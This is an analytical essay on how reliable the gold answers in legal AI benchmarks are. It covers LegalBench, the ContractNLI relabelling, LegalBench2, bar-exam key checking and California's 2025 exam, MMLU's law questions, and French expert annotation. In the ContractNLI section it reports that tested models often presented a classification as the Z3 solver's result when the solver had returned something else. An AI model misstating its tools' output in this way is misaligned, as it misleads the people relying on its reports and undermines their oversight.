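In another task, a model reads part of a decision by the Tax Court of Canada and reports whether the court allowed the appeal, dismissed it, or did neither in that passage. The builders had ChatGPT classify the excerpts, then chose 250 and reviewed the outcomes by hand, correcting some. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but a reviewer who sees a suggested answer is not an independent second annotator. By convention, the task counts a partly successful appeal as "allowed". In one example, the taxpayer got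 a 25% reduction and the court confirmed the rest of the assessment. The gold answer is "allowed", though a lawyer who had expected to win outright might describe the result differently.

A single wrong label can matter a great deal here because LegalBench scores unbalanced tasks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Only 12 of the 244 test excerpts belong to the class "other", so one bad label among them changes the accuracy for that class by 1/12, or 8.3 points, and the final score by a third of that, or 2.8 points. The same mistake would change plain accuracy by 0.4 points.

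For the citation tasks, the gold answer is the case a judge cited. The builders collected 55 sentences from federal appeals court opinions published after January 1, 2023, and the model has to name the case that supports each one. Because many cases might support the same sentence, which would make it difficult to prove a model's answer wrong, they kept only sentences that quote the cited case and have a single citation. This helps, but it doesn't always leave one right answer. One sentence states that courts construe insurance exclusions strictly against the insurer. Courts have long repeated that principle, so a model could name a valid authority and still be marked wrong because the judge cited *Nationwide v. Cosenza*.

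LegalBench accepts more than one answer in at least one task, where the model must extract the term that a sentence from a Supreme Court opinion defines. A few sentences allow more than one choice, and any permissible term counts as correct.

### Labels inherited from older data sets

According to Guha and colleagues' list, 101 of the 162 tasks come from previously published data. Most belong to four families: 38 from CUAD (annotated commercial contracts), 34 from MAUD (multiple-choice questions about merger agreements), 14 from ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements), and nine from OPP-115 (privacy policies). A further 16 tasks use online legal advice forum posts from the Learned Hands data set and ask whether a post raises issues in a certain area of law. In one post, somebody on state support wonders why social services want a year of bank records, and the gold answer is that the post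 does concern public benefits.

LegalBench often changed the question when it reused such labels, so an agreement figure for the old question is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are for the new one.

CUAD shows how this can happen. In the original, annotators read 500 contracts, some over a hundred pages long, and marked the passages that belonged to up to 41 types of clause. For LegalBench, Guha and colleagues took the marked passages out of the contracts and turned the annotators' questions into yes/no items. One question is whether a clause gives a party the right to audit the other party's books, records or premises. Among the passages with the gold answer "yes" is a sentence requiring that all audits "under this Section" be carried out by an independent accountant. On its own, this sentence gives nobody a right to audit. An annotator with the whole contract could see that it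 belonged to an audit provision and was right to mark it, but a lawyer who sees only the sentence could just as correctly answer no.

Other printed examples have the same problem. In the liquidated damages task, the question is whether a clause awards liquidated damages. In the example clause, the parties agree that another provision, which does award them, is not an adequate remedy. Two lawyers who agree completely about the contract could still disagree about these items because of how the task is worded. A better question would remove that disagreement.

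The gold answers for the "no" items could be wrong for a different reason. For each type of clause, Guha and colleagues drew an equal number of clauses at random from the other types to serve as "no" items. But a clause can belong to several types. One clause they print as an example of an irrevocable licence grants a perpetual and irrevocable licence, so it is also a licence grant. If the random draw put it among the "no" items for licence grants, the gold answer would be wrong. Guha and colleagues do not mention checking for such overlaps.

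At least one inherited task has labeling mistakes that a non-lawyer can spot. The task sorts clauses from online terms of service into eight potentially unfair types, plus "other". Guha and colleagues print nine examples, and at least seven have labels that plainly don't fit. A clause sending all disputes to binding arbitration is labeled "contract by using", a clause choosing the laws of Ireland is labeled "limitation of liability", and one requiring disputes to go to a court in Salt Lake County is labeled "unilateral termination". The type names were probably scrambled during the conversion. The errors may appear only in the printed table, but it's worth checking the data file before using the task. Guha and colleagues write in the benchmark's documentation that they had found no errors so far and would publish any that came up.

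LegalBench made a smaller change to the tax items it inherited from SARA. It accepts an amount within 10% of SARA's answer but drops the $5,000 allowance in SARA's original rule. On the item from OpenAI's demonstration, a model that applied the law in force would therefore pass under SARA's rule but fail under LegalBench's.

### The insurance-policy task

If contested items got into LegalBench anywhere, the task on insurance policies is a likely place. It has 138 items, with an average length of 87 words, and the model must decide whether a policy covers a particular claim. Some claims are easy, such as a house fire under a fire policy. But insurance wording is full of general words that have the uncertain margin Hart described, and people mostly argue about coverage when the facts fall in that margin. (One of LegalBench's authors, Brandon Waldon, has also worked on predicting when readers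 of a legal document will reach a consensus about it.)

Suppose an insurance policy covers theft "from a locked vehicle". Alice locks the doors of her convertible but leaves the roof down, and a thief reaches in and takes her laptop. A benchmark builder asks 20 people whether the policy covers the loss, and 11 say yes, six say no and three can't decide. If the most common answer wins, the gold answer is "covered". If the builder requires two-thirds of the votes, no answer qualifies and the item needs a third label such as "ambiguous". The gold answer therefore depends on the threshold. It also depends heavily on chance, because with only 20 respondents the margin of error on the 11 yes votes is about 22 percentage points. Another 20 people could easily have produced a majority for "not covered", or a clear consensus for "covered".

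It also matters who votes and what they think the question is. Ordinary policyholders can show how people understand the words, while insurance lawyers may instead answer how a court would rule. The lawyers know the principle in the citation task, that courts construe exclusions strictly against the insurer. If Alice's policy covered theft in general but excluded theft from an unlocked vehicle, a lawyer could find the exclusion ambiguous and therefore conclude that she would be paid. The right label would then be "ambiguous" if the item is about the wording, but "covered" if it is about the outcome. If the item doesn't specify which is meant, people who see the case the same way will disagree on the label.

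### ContractNLI under strict logic

ContractNLI, one of the inherited data sets, provides the clearest measurement of how much a gold answer can depend on the standard behind it. It pairs 607 confidentiality agreements with 17 statements, such as that the party receiving confidential information may copy some of it. For each pair, the original annotators recorded whether the agreement supports the statement (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or doesn't mention it (neutral).

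*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 400 of these examples under a stricter standard from formal logic. A statement is entailed only if it must be true whenever the contract text is true. It is contradicted only if the two cannot both be true. Everything else is neutral, including statements that any lawyer would accept but that need an extra assumption.

This changed 109 labels. LegalBench reduces the three original labels to two, with "yes" for entailment and "no" for the others, so only some of the changes would change an answer in its format.

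| Original label | New label | Examples | Would LegalBench's answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 | Yes |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 | No |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 | Yes |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 | No |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 | Yes |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 | Yes |

Out of 400 examples, 27% got a new label and 87 would change between yes and no. These figures need caution because Wang and colleagues report totals for the three labels that add up to 500 rather than 400, and don't explain the difference.

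Most of the changed labels went from entailment to neutral because contracts leave a lot unsaid. In one example, a clause requires the recipient to use the information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. A lawyer would normally accept this, assuming that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The clause doesn't guarantee this, so the strict label is neutral.

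LegalBench's examples include a similar inference. The question is whether a clause allows the recipient to copy confidential information, and the clause provides that any copies a party makes are also confidential. The gold answer is yes. A lawyer reasons that the parties are unlikely to have regulated copies if they had meant to ban them. In strict logic the answer is no, because a rule about what happens when someone makes a copy is compatible with a ban on copying, just as a law on the disposal of stolen goods is compatible with a ban on theft. Neither answer is a careless mistake. The two people giving them may agree about what the contract requires but disagree about how much a reader may add to the text, and LegalBench's instruction to identify whether the clause "provides" something doesn't settle that.

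A stricter standard of proof cannot explain every change. It should only change entailments and contradictions to neutral, but 20 examples changed in some other way. Those changes are more likely to come from mistakes in the old or new labels, or from passages that the two sets of annotators read differently. These examples would be the best ones to recheck first.

The logical standard did not end disagreement either. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and a logician settled the rest. Cohen's kappa was 0.627, which implies chance agreement of about 49%. Wang and colleagues describe this kappa as substantial agreement, though it is a little below the 0.67 that Artstein and Poesio mention as an accepted threshold. The annotators mostly differed over whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and even those trained in formal reasoning had trouble with long sentences.

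Even strict entailment relies on conventions about what words mean. One contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and the statement to be judged is that confidential information may include what someone conveys verbally. Wang and colleagues label it neutral because treating speech as a form of disclosure is an assumption. But in another case, they treat a duty to return all tangible information and destroy electronic copies as contradicting permission to retain some information afterwards. That also requires an assumption, that nothing confidential is left in a form that is neither tangible nor electronic, such as an employee's memory. Somebody has to decide which assumptions the wording justifies, and the annotators didn't always decide the same way.

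Models had trouble with the strict standard too. Wang and colleagues added 210 modified examples and tested five models on the enlarged set. With the annotation guidelines as its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63.1% right. On 20.3% of all examples it answered "entailment" where the gold answer was neutral, an error one would expect from a reader who fills gaps the way lawyers do. Its accuracy rose to 83.0% when it translated the text into logical formulas before classifying them. When Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, worked from the translations, accuracy was 74.5%. Z3 did worse than the model's own reading of the formulas for all five models, partly because the translations left out assumptions or contained code that wouldn't run. The models' higher scores did not come from sound proofs. The models often presented a classification as Z3's result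 when running Z3 returned something else, at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%.

Unlike SARA's program, Z3 could fail its test, because people, not the solver, had set the labels. Wang and colleagues also propose that when the solver returns "neutral", it could list the smallest set of assumptions that would change the answer to entailment or contradiction. A lawyer could then decide whether to accept them. For the clause about copies, the only assumption might be that the parties would not regulate something they had forbidden.

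### LegalBench2

Guha has since announced a successor, *LegalBench2*, built on nearly the opposite premise. He writes that in much legal work, one response can be somewhat better than another and experts can reasonably disagree about which is better. He says most tests of legal AI, including the original LegalBench, treat a response as either right or wrong and assume that experts agree on which it is. In LegalBench2, several expert attorneys compare responses in pairs and choose the better one, and their choices produce a ranking. The tasks come from litigation, transactional work, legal education, legal aid, arbitration and other fields. The announcement, an abstract for a talk, doesn't include the number of tasks or attorneys or any agreement figure, so it is too early to know how far the attorneys differ.

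The design improves on a single stored answer because it can keep each attorney's opinion. Guha plans leaderboards for individual attorneys, on which a model could come first for one and fourth for another. Merging the opinions into one ranking is difficult. Suppose three attorneys each rank three draft letters, A, B and C, from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so majority voting produces no best letter even though each attorney's ranking is consistent.

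A preference also reveals less about the law than a yes or no does. Two memos for the taxpayer with the interlocutory decree might both conclude that she probably still counts as married, but one states this in three lines and the other adds two pages on the risk that a court would disagree. An attorney who advises anxious clients may prefer the long memo, and one who advises busy executives may prefer the short one, even though they read the statute the same way. Two attorneys who disagree about the correct conclusion could produce the same split in votes. To tell these cases apart, the builders would also need to record the attorneys' reasons or ask about the legal conclusion separately.

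The difference will matter more if the rankings are used to train models. Guha wants to use them to build and validate automated judges, language models that predict the attorneys' preferences, and to use those judges in training other models. A judge fitted to one attorney would reward the responses that attorney prefers, while a judge fitted to all of them would have to turn split votes into a reward. If it learns only which response won, the reward won't reflect the disagreement that LegalBench2 was designed to record.

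## How do bar exams fix their answer keys?

To practise law in most of the United States, people have to pass a bar exam. A large part of the score comes from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions that the nonprofit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes for states and territories. A wrong key (the exam writers' term for a gold answer) could keep somebody from getting a licence, so NCBE describes far more checking than the builders of SARA or LegalBench do. Unlike those builders, NCBE also has a large group of people who answer each question without having seen the key.

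### From first draft to scored question

Hill (2015), who ran the process as the exam's program director, describes in *MBE Test Development* how a question is written and reviewed. Each of the seven subjects has a committee of five to seven law professors, practising attorneys and judges. One member drafts a question on an assigned topic, an editor with a law degree suggests changes, and the committee discusses it at one of its two annual meetings. A practitioner and a professor from outside the committee then consider whether the question tests a core concept, has realistic facts and is free of bias.

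The exam tests minimum competence, so committees reject questions about areas of law that are "too nuanced" for a new lawyer. Either a member rewrites the question or NCBE retires it before any candidate sees it. This is probably the stage where contested questions begin to be removed, since unsettled points of law are rarely ones that every new lawyer must know.

NCBE then tries out the questions, unscored, on a real exam. Since February 2017, each exam has had 25 unscored questions among its 200, and candidates can't tell which ones they are. NCBE scores a trial question on a later exam only if it was neither too easy nor too hard and the candidates who got it right also tended to do well on the whole exam. At two more meetings, the committee checks that each question proposed for scoring tests current law and has the right key. After the exam, staff run the statistics again before releasing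 scores. If a question was extremely difficult or candidates complained about it, committee members discuss whether it contains an error or misled people.

The people who confirm a key already know what it is, and many of them helped write the question. The candidates answer without knowing the key, and there are many of them, but they are not yet lawyers. Hill doesn't describe any experts answering the questions this way.

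### The best answer under the general rule

The exam's directions tell candidates to choose the best of four options and to apply the generally accepted view of the law unless a question specifies otherwise. The best option can still be open to dispute. In *Multiple Choice Drafting Guidelines*, Case (2020), writing as NCBE's director of testing, requires the key to be "clearly better than the other options". She also tells writers to avoid conditional options, such as "Yes, but only if". Lawyers often express doubt in that form, so without such options, candidates who have doubts must still commit to an answer.

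One of Hill's sample questions shows how much the two directions can settle. A builder agrees to construct a company's headquarters for a fixed price of $100 million. A tornado shuts down the country's biggest supplier of structural steel, steel prices rise by 20%, and the two sides orally agree to raise the contract price to $101 million. The company later refuses to pay the extra million. According to the key, the builder will probably win because the change was fair and equitable given the unanticipated price rise. One wrong option is that the builder loses because the company received nothing in return for its promise.

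That wrong option would be correct under the traditional common-law rule, because the builder already had a duty to finish the job for $100 million. The key instead follows the newer rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law. Even under the newer rule, the company's lawyer could argue that the purpose of a fixed price is to make the builder bear the risk of expensive steel. But candidates only have to decide whether the builder is "likely" to win, and the other three options are worse under that rule. Lawyers on opposite sides of the case could therefore both choose the keyed answer.

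Another of Hill's sample questions handles a disagreement between states by making the disagreement part of the correct answer. A brother and sister own land as joint tenants, which means that when one dies the other takes the whole. The sister mortgages her interest. The brother dies and leaves everything to a cousin, and the sister later pays off the mortgage. In some states a mortgage transfers title to the lender, which ends the joint tenancy, so the cousin inherits the brother's share. In other states a mortgage is only a claim against the land, so the joint tenancy continues and the sister owns everything. The keyed answer is that the outcome depends on which theory the state follows. Lawyers from both kinds of state can accept that answer, whereas a yes/no question about whether the cousin owns a share would have forced the author to choose one theory.

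### Item discrimination

The trial uses a statistic called item discrimination, the correlation between getting a question right and total exam score. It ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means candidates who got the question right had higher total scores, on average, than those who got it wrong.

Here are three invented questions and eight invented candidates.

| Candidate's total score | Settled question | Disputed question | Question with a missed exception |
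|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 85 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 80 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 75 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 65 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 60 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 55 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 50 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Average total of those who got it right | 78.75 | 70 | 61.25 |
| Average total of those who got it wrong | 61.25 | 70 | 78.75 |
| Item discrimination | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |

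To get the last row, we take the average total of the candidates who got the question right and subtract the average total of those who got it wrong. We then divide the difference by the standard deviation of all the totals (13.69 here) and multiply by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of candidates who got the question right. For the settled question, this is (78.75 − 61.25) / 13.69 × 0.5, or about 0.64.

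Half of the candidates match the key on each question, so the percentage correct would not distinguish the questions. On the disputed question, the four strongest candidates split two to two, and so do the four weakest. Knowing more law doesn't help candidates match the key, so discrimination is zero and the examiners drop the question. On the question in the last column, the author overlooked an exception. Most of the strong candidates noticed it and chose another option, while most of the weak ones applied the simple rule the author had in mind. Discrimination is therefore clearly negative, which is a good reason to suspect the key.

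Hill gives no numerical cut-offs, but the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, published its own in 2025. In its *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, the target for discrimination is above 0.10, and between 30% and 80% of candidates should choose the key.

The discrimination statistic detects a dispute only if the dispute divides the candidates. If practising lawyers disagree about a point but every popular bar course teaches the same answer, the candidates who studied hardest will give that answer and the question will have a high value. A low value doesn't prove that there is a dispute, because a misprint or a topic that nobody studied could also lower the value.

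Even so, the process must remove many contested items. Imagine that a committee drafts 100 questions, of which 20 are contested, and that its reviews and the trial eliminate 15 of those along with eight of the settled ones. Of the 77 that survive, five are contested, so the share has fallen from 20% to about 6%. If lawyers then agree on nearly all the surviving questions, some of that agreement exists because the examiners threw out the questions on which people split. It would be a mistake to infer that lawyers agree equally often about law in general. (Litigation tends to select in the opposite direction, since people are more likely to fight over a point that is uncertain.)

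### California's exam of February 2025

In February 2025, California gave a bar exam that had skipped much of this process. The State Bar wanted to save money by letting people take the exam remotely, which NCBE does not allow with its questions. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar signed a contract for new questions with Kaplan, a test-preparation company, in August 2024, which left six months to write and check them. NCBE may take up to three years.

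Kaplan wrote 117 of the 200 questions. Another 54 came from the State Bar's own exam for first-year law students, but some topics, such as the constitutional limits on police searches, were still not covered. When staff noticed in October, they asked ACS Ventures, the firm that analysed the exam's statistics, to write the missing questions. ACS used ChatGPT to draft them and then edited their structure. According to the State Bar, ACS did not check whether the law in them was accurate. Twenty-nine of these questions appeared on the exam.

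Panels made up mainly of law school staff and recently licensed lawyers reviewed all 200 questions without knowing who had written them. A single expert was then supposed to check the law in all seven subjects, while NCBE uses 14 outside experts for that job. The State Bar told the court that every question had gone through expert review before the exam. But the auditor's account implies that the expert first saw 23 of them twelve days before the exam, in a final check of the full set. The expert found six questions that might be legally inaccurate and 60 that needed small corrections. The State Bar made none of the changes, because it had already printed the materials.

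The State Bar also tested few questions beforehand. It tried out 49 in November 2024 and kept the 35 that performed best, so the other 165 questions on the real exam had not been tried on candidates. ACS then calculated the statistics that NCBE would have had before the exam, and flagged 40 questions. A table from the audit, *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026), gives the results by source.

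| Source | Questions | Flagged for performance | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
| First-year exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| ACS Ventures, using ChatGPT | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |

The AI-drafted questions clearly did worse, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI to draft questions. ACS wrote its questions to fill gaps, nearly half of them were on criminal law and procedure, and a few were flagged for being too easy (on two of these, 96% of candidates chose the keyed answer). The auditor did not object to the use of AI itself and put more blame on the rush and the weak reviews.

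The State Bar published the answers to all 29 of these questions. On one criminal law question, 50% of candidates chose option B and only 34% chose the key. Discrimination was −0.15, meaning that candidates who chose the key tended to have lower total scores, and the State Bar removed the question. The key may have been wrong, the facts unclear, or the law unsettled, and each of these would produce the same statistics. On another criminal law question, just 18% chose the key and 56% chose the same wrong option, so a majority vote among candidates would have changed the answer. But discrimination was 0.14, and the State Bar counted the question.

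These figures also show how selection improves a set of questions. Average discrimination was about 0.13 across all 29 AI-drafted questions. Removing the six with negative values raised the average for the other 23 to 0.18, close to 0.21 for the scored Kaplan questions and 0.19 for the first-year ones. A researcher who had only the scored questions would see little difference between the three sources.

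The expert had doubted six questions on legal grounds. ACS had already dropped two of them when it chose the 175 questions it meant to score. It removed the other four only after the State Bar relayed the expert's concerns, which brought the total removed to 29. Two of the six had been among the best-performing questions in the November trial. If the expert was right about those two, the candidates who knew the most law were matching a faulty key. The auditor does not print the questions or explain what was wrong with them, so the key could have been plainly wrong, or another expert could have defended it.

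Law teachers were angry when the State Bar disclosed in April that AI had helped draft some of the questions. One, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam drafted by non-lawyers with AI help*, called it "irresponsible and reckless" to use questions that ACS's non-lawyers had drafted. An opinion piece in the Daily Journal pointed out that ACS both drafted questions and judged how well they performed. The second objection seems stronger, because lawyers did review the drafts, whereas ACS was evaluating its own work when it decided which questions to keep. The State Bar replied that it had confidence in the questions' validity, Fortune reported.

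The state's Supreme Court justices said they hadn't known about the AI either, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Bar Says Contractor Used ChatGPT for Exam Prompts* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025) reported that they approved the scoring on May 2 but remained concerned about how the questions had been drafted. They ordered the State Bar to return to the MBE for July.

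The exam software had crashed and frozen for about half of the candidates who answered a survey. To compensate, the State Bar set a low pass mark, estimated scores for blank answers, and changed how it counted some written work. These adjustments, not bad questions, explain why the pass rate was 65.3% instead of the 36% initially estimated.

### Bar questions in AI benchmarks

AI researchers have reused bar-style questions because they come with keys and are easy to score. The best-known collection is the professional law section of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Law is the largest subject, with 1,534. Students helped to gather MMLU's questions from free online sources, and its builders documented little about how they checked them, according to Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*

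A question copied into a benchmark keeps its answer key but can lose the exam directions that justified the answer. MMLU's law questions often depend on US law without stating this, as Gema and colleagues note, and the answers may go out of date. NCBE's committees recheck each scored question against current law, but a question in a frozen benchmark stays as it was when it was copied.

Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Reviewers looked for each question's original source, then judged whether the question was clear and the key was right. They flagged 18 of the 100 law questions, compared with an estimated 6.5% for MMLU as a whole. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true rate for law could be roughly 10% to 26%.

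| Problem | Law questions, out of 100 | Estimate for all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| More than one correct answer | 11 | 1.54% |
| Unclear question | 4 | 2.47% |
| Wrong key | 2 | 1.42% |
| Unclear options | 1 | 0.44% |
| No correct answer | 0 | 0.62% |

Wrong keys are hardly more common in law than elsewhere. Most of the excess comes from questions with more than one correct answer. Some of these may be contested items, but the missing directions could explain others. In the example of the builder and the steel, a reviewer who hasn't been told to apply the generally accepted rule would find that "the builder wins" is right in some states and "the builder loses" is right in others. A reviewer who marks every defensible option as correct would also flag questions where the examiners meant candidates to pick the better of two acceptable answers. In both cases the key was reasonable in the original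 exam, and restoring a line of instructions would fix the question.

It's also uncertain whether another team would flag the same 18. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three reviewers for five subjects, none of which was law. Cohen's kappa for whether a question had an error ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic.

Removing the flagged questions changed how the ten models ranked in law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed first, but GPT-4 fell from second to sixth and Qwen2 72B rose from tenth to second. The new ranking isn't very secure either, because only 82 questions were left and the gap between GPT-4 and Qwen2 72B was about five questions.

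Some models did at least as well on the flagged law questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answers, since a model should not be able to match a faulty key by reasoning. That inference is fair where the key is wrong, but it is weaker for law, because in 11 of the 18 questions the key was presumably one of several correct answers, and a model could reach it by reasoning.

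The early debate about AI and the bar exam largely ignored the answer keys. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth of test takers. A 2024 reassessment ranked it considerably lower, mainly because it compared GPT-4 with a different group of test takers.

More recent benchmarks also use exam questions. Bar Exam QA (2025) uses multiple-choice bar questions, and LEXam uses Swiss law exams, including questions that require a written answer. A professor who sets a course exam knows what the course taught, which helps settle the answer, but usually can't test the questions on thousands of candidates to find the bad ones.

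### Essays and their graders

Bar exams have no answer key for written answers. For the essays that NCBE supplies, graders receive an analysis illustrating what an excellent answer might discuss, according to NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner. Graders decide how much credit to give for a good argument that the analysis does not mention.

In California, one grader normally reads each written answer. Depending on the candidate's score, different graders may then read the answers again, and the State Bar averages the two scores. For the February 2025 exam, it used the higher score instead, to make up for the exam's technical failures. As a result, another 227 people passed, or 5.4% of the 4,231 who took the exam. The two readings had given each of them different scores.

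The 227 do not measure how often graders disagree, however, because a gap of a few points changes the result for a candidate just below the pass mark but not for one far from it. Measuring agreement would require the State Bar to publish both scores for every answer that graders read twice, but the auditor's report gives only the effect on the pass rate.

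## How often do legal experts disagree on the same item?

Measuring disagreement requires asking several experts the same question and keeping their separate answers. Builders of legal data sets often skip one of these steps. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025), citing Braun's review, reports that many studies use a single annotator or don't report agreement. Earlier work on explaining predicted case outcomes had relied on one expert's annotations. For *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in European human rights law to annotate the same 50 cases.

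Later researchers cite the averages from Braun's review of 29 publications as 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. If yes and no were equally common, a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 would mean that two annotators disagreed on 12 of every 100 items. But each average can include only the publications that reported that coefficient, and data set builders whose annotators agreed poorly have a reason not to report it. The coefficients also come from different data sets with different labels, so the higher average for Cohen's kappa doesn't mean that pairs of annotators agree better than larger panels.

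When annotators disagree, benchmark builders can choose the gold answer by vote, let a more senior person decide, or make the annotators discuss the item until they settle on a label. Koref and colleagues, following Braun, call this last method "forced agreement".

### Two experts and 1,015 French passages

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to trace a disagreement from the first labels to the models' scores. The task is to decide whether a passage from a French court decision applies a particular article of the Civil Code without citing it. Article 1192, for example, forbids courts to interpret clear contract clauses. In one passage, a judge wrote, without mentioning the article, that a court must apply a contract's clear terms if no interpretation is necessary. Both annotators counted the passage as an application of Article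 1192.

This question is about what a court did, so two lawyers could agree on what article 1192 requires and still disagree about whether the judge relied on it. In SARA's cases, the task is instead to decide whether a rule applies to some facts, although both tasks involve matching a general rule to a particular text.

Three of the researchers, all trained in French civil law, labelled the data. Two of them independently labelled all 1,015 pairs of passage and article, and could open the full court decision if needed.

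| | Annotator 2 says yes | Annotator 2 says no |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 says yes | 425 | 83 |
| Annotator 1 says no | 256 | 251 |

The two annotators gave the same answer on 676 pairs, or 66.6%. Annotator 1 said yes to half the pairs and Annotator 2 to two-thirds, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.33, half the usual threshold of 0.67.

Some of the disagreement arose because Annotator 1 was stricter. If that were the only difference between the two annotators, Annotator 2 would have accepted every pair that Annotator 1 accepted, plus another 173, and they would have disagreed only on those 173. They disagreed on 339 pairs, so strictness accounts for about half of the disagreement.

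In one disputed passage, a court held that the copy of a credit offer was only a "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase used in article 1361. Annotator 2 took this as an application of the article, but Annotator 1 did not, because consumer credit comes under a separate code with its own rules of proof.

The third expert adjudicated the 339 disputed pairs and said no to 314 of them, or 92.6%. Floro and colleagues report that the adjudicator sided with Annotator 1 in 73.5% of the disputes. Their totals imply that this was because Annotator 1 had said no in most of the disputes and the adjudicator nearly always said no, regardless of which annotator had said yes. The adjudicator rejected 240 of the 256 pairs that only Annotator 2 had accepted and 74 of the 83 that only Annotator 1 had accepted.

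In practice, a pair almost always needed a yes from both annotators to get the gold answer "yes". Of the 450 pairs with that answer, 425 got it this way. The adjudicator did not review those 425, and an expert that strict might have rejected some of them too.

Annotator 1 answered "yes" for 50% of the pairs and Annotator 2 for 67%. After adjudication, the share was 44%. Floro and colleagues scored ten models against each set of labels. The results for three of the models show how much the scores depend on which set is used.

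| Model | How often it says yes | Accuracy by Annotator 1's labels | Accuracy by Annotator 2's labels | Accuracy by the adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22% | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66% | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94% | 54% | 69% | 49% |

LLaMA's accuracy is 16 points higher than Gemma's on the adjudicated labels but 22 points lower on Annotator 2's. Neither model interprets French law especially well. LLaMA seldom answers yes and Gemma nearly always does, so each scores well against an expert with the same tendency. Most of the reversal disappears under the Matthews correlation, which gives no credit for a general tendency to answer yes or no. On that measure, LLaMA leads by 0.28 to 0.17 on the adjudicated labels, and the two are almost level on Annotator 2's. A benchmark that reports plain accuracy against one expert's gold answers may therefore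 be ranking models partly by how closely their tendency to answer yes matches that expert's.

### Do models fail where experts disagree?

Floro and colleagues also trained models on the adjudicated labels and combined four of them into an ensemble, which got 77% of the pairs right. Their main finding was that the ensemble's false positives, the pairs it labeled yes when the gold answer was no, were concentrated among the disputed pairs. Only a third of all pairs were disputed, but they accounted for 45 of the 66 false positives, or about two-thirds.

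This way of putting it exaggerates the effect. A false positive can only occur on a pair whose gold answer is no, and the adjudicator had answered no for nearly every disputed pair, so 314 of the 565 "no" pairs (56%) were disputed. If errors were scattered at random among the "no" pairs, about 37 of the 66 false positives would have been on disputed pairs. Error rates give a fairer comparison. Floro and colleagues report that the ensemble wrongly answered yes for 14.3% of the disputed "no" pairs and 8.4% of the agreed ones.

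That difference is still substantial. Seven of the nine individual classifiers had significantly more false positives on disputed pairs, and the pattern held when the researchers controlled for text length and shared words.

However, the ensemble made far more mistakes of the opposite kind. It output no for 172 pairs whose gold answer was yes. Only 25 disputed pairs have a gold answer of yes, so both experts must have said yes to at least 147 of the 172.

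| | Disputed pairs | Agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer is no | 314 | 251 |
| Ensemble wrongly says yes | 45 (14.3%) | 21 (8.4%) |
| Gold answer is yes | 25 | 425 |
| Ensemble wrongly says no | At most 25 | At least 147 (34.6%) |
| All errors | At most 70 of 339 (20.6%) | At least 168 of 676 (24.9%) |

Overall, then, the ensemble got a smaller share of the disputed pairs wrong than of the agreed ones, which is hard to square with the paper's title. The totals and the false-positive rates can point in opposite directions because the ensemble is much better at recognising a "no" than a "yes", and nearly all the disputed pairs are "no". Among pairs with the gold answer "no", the disputed ones do seem to be harder. (Floro and colleagues looked for the same effect among the "yes" pairs and found it in the same direction, but 25 disputed pairs were too few to establish it.)

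Expert disagreement is most useful as a warning that the ensemble's yes answers may be wrong. When the ensemble answered yes on a disputed pair, the gold answer was no at least 64% of the time, compared with at most 8% for agreed pairs. But much of that gap comes from the adjudicator's tendency to answer no. On each of the 45 disputed false positives, one trained expert had also answered yes, so an adjudicator who chose yes more often would have made some of the ensemble's answers correct.

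Floro and colleagues also ranked the pairs by how likely the article was to apply, without training on the labels. Of the top 200 pairs, 151 had the gold answer "yes", so a lawyer looking for examples of an article being applied would find the list useful. Of the other 49, 29 (59%) were disputed, barely more than the 56% expected by chance.

### Items that a model had already filtered

The 1,015 pairs are not a representative sample of French court decisions. Floro and colleagues started with 182,155 decisions and used a search model trained on explicit citations to find 40,566 pairs in which the passage resembled the article. They then gave each pair to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with instructions to answer no if there was any doubt. o3 accepted 4,206 pairs, about 10%. One of the researchers picked the final 1,015 from these, giving priority to covering many articles.

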